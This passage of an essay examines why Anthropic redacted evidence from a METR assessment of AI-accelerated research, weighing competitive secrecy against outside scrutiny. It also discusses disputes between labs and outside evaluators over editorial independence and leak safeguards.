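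The redactions are better evidence of what Anthropic believes than a remark in an interview. Anthropic had invited METR in, and the redactions made the assessment less convincing to outsiders. If Anthropic had been sure that every competitor already knew the material, it would have had little reason to weaken the assessment by redacting it.

The belief need not be strong, though. Suppose that publishing the evidence would cost Anthropic $100 million if rivals did not already have it and nothing if they did, while redacting it would cost $5 million in lost credibility. The company should redact if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that rivals lack the information. With these invented figures, its managers could be 90% confident that the material was a silent multiple and still remove it.

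"Other AI developers" is also a broad group, and publication would inform all of them, including the weakest. Publishing a technique that OpenAI and Google had already found could still accelerate a smaller company, so Anthropic's description could be accurate even if the technique gave Anthropic no lead over its closest competitors.

Evidence could help a rival even if it reveals no techniques. Figures on how much a company spends on each line of research, or how quickly a project improved, could help a rival decide where to put its own staff, much as the release of o1 did. Anthropic could also be wrong about what its rivals know, as OpenAI reportedly was about its reasoning method.

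METR could not determine from Anthropic's files whether the results were unique, because the files cover only what Anthropic has, not what its competitors have. Its task was to assess how fast AI was speeding up research. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. The missing pages may therefore not contain a clear answer.

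Companies have been more willing to publish measurements of their pace than details of their methods. Pachocki accepted that OpenAI's loss curve gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. These measurements are useful to the public, but they would not reveal whether two companies rely on the same unpublished technique.

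Arguments over publication will probably continue, because the same facts can matter to both safety and competitors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet both companies had been seeking control over publication, partly because they feared that evaluators working inside a laboratory might take what they learned to a rival, people familiar with the talks told Reuters. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings said that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

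One proposed safeguard would have laboratory employees watch evaluators as they work. Another would stop evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. The second is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it would also separate the people best placed to notice that two laboratories were keeping the same technique secret. An evaluator who later moved to another laboratory might still recognise a technique, but would probably not be free to say so.
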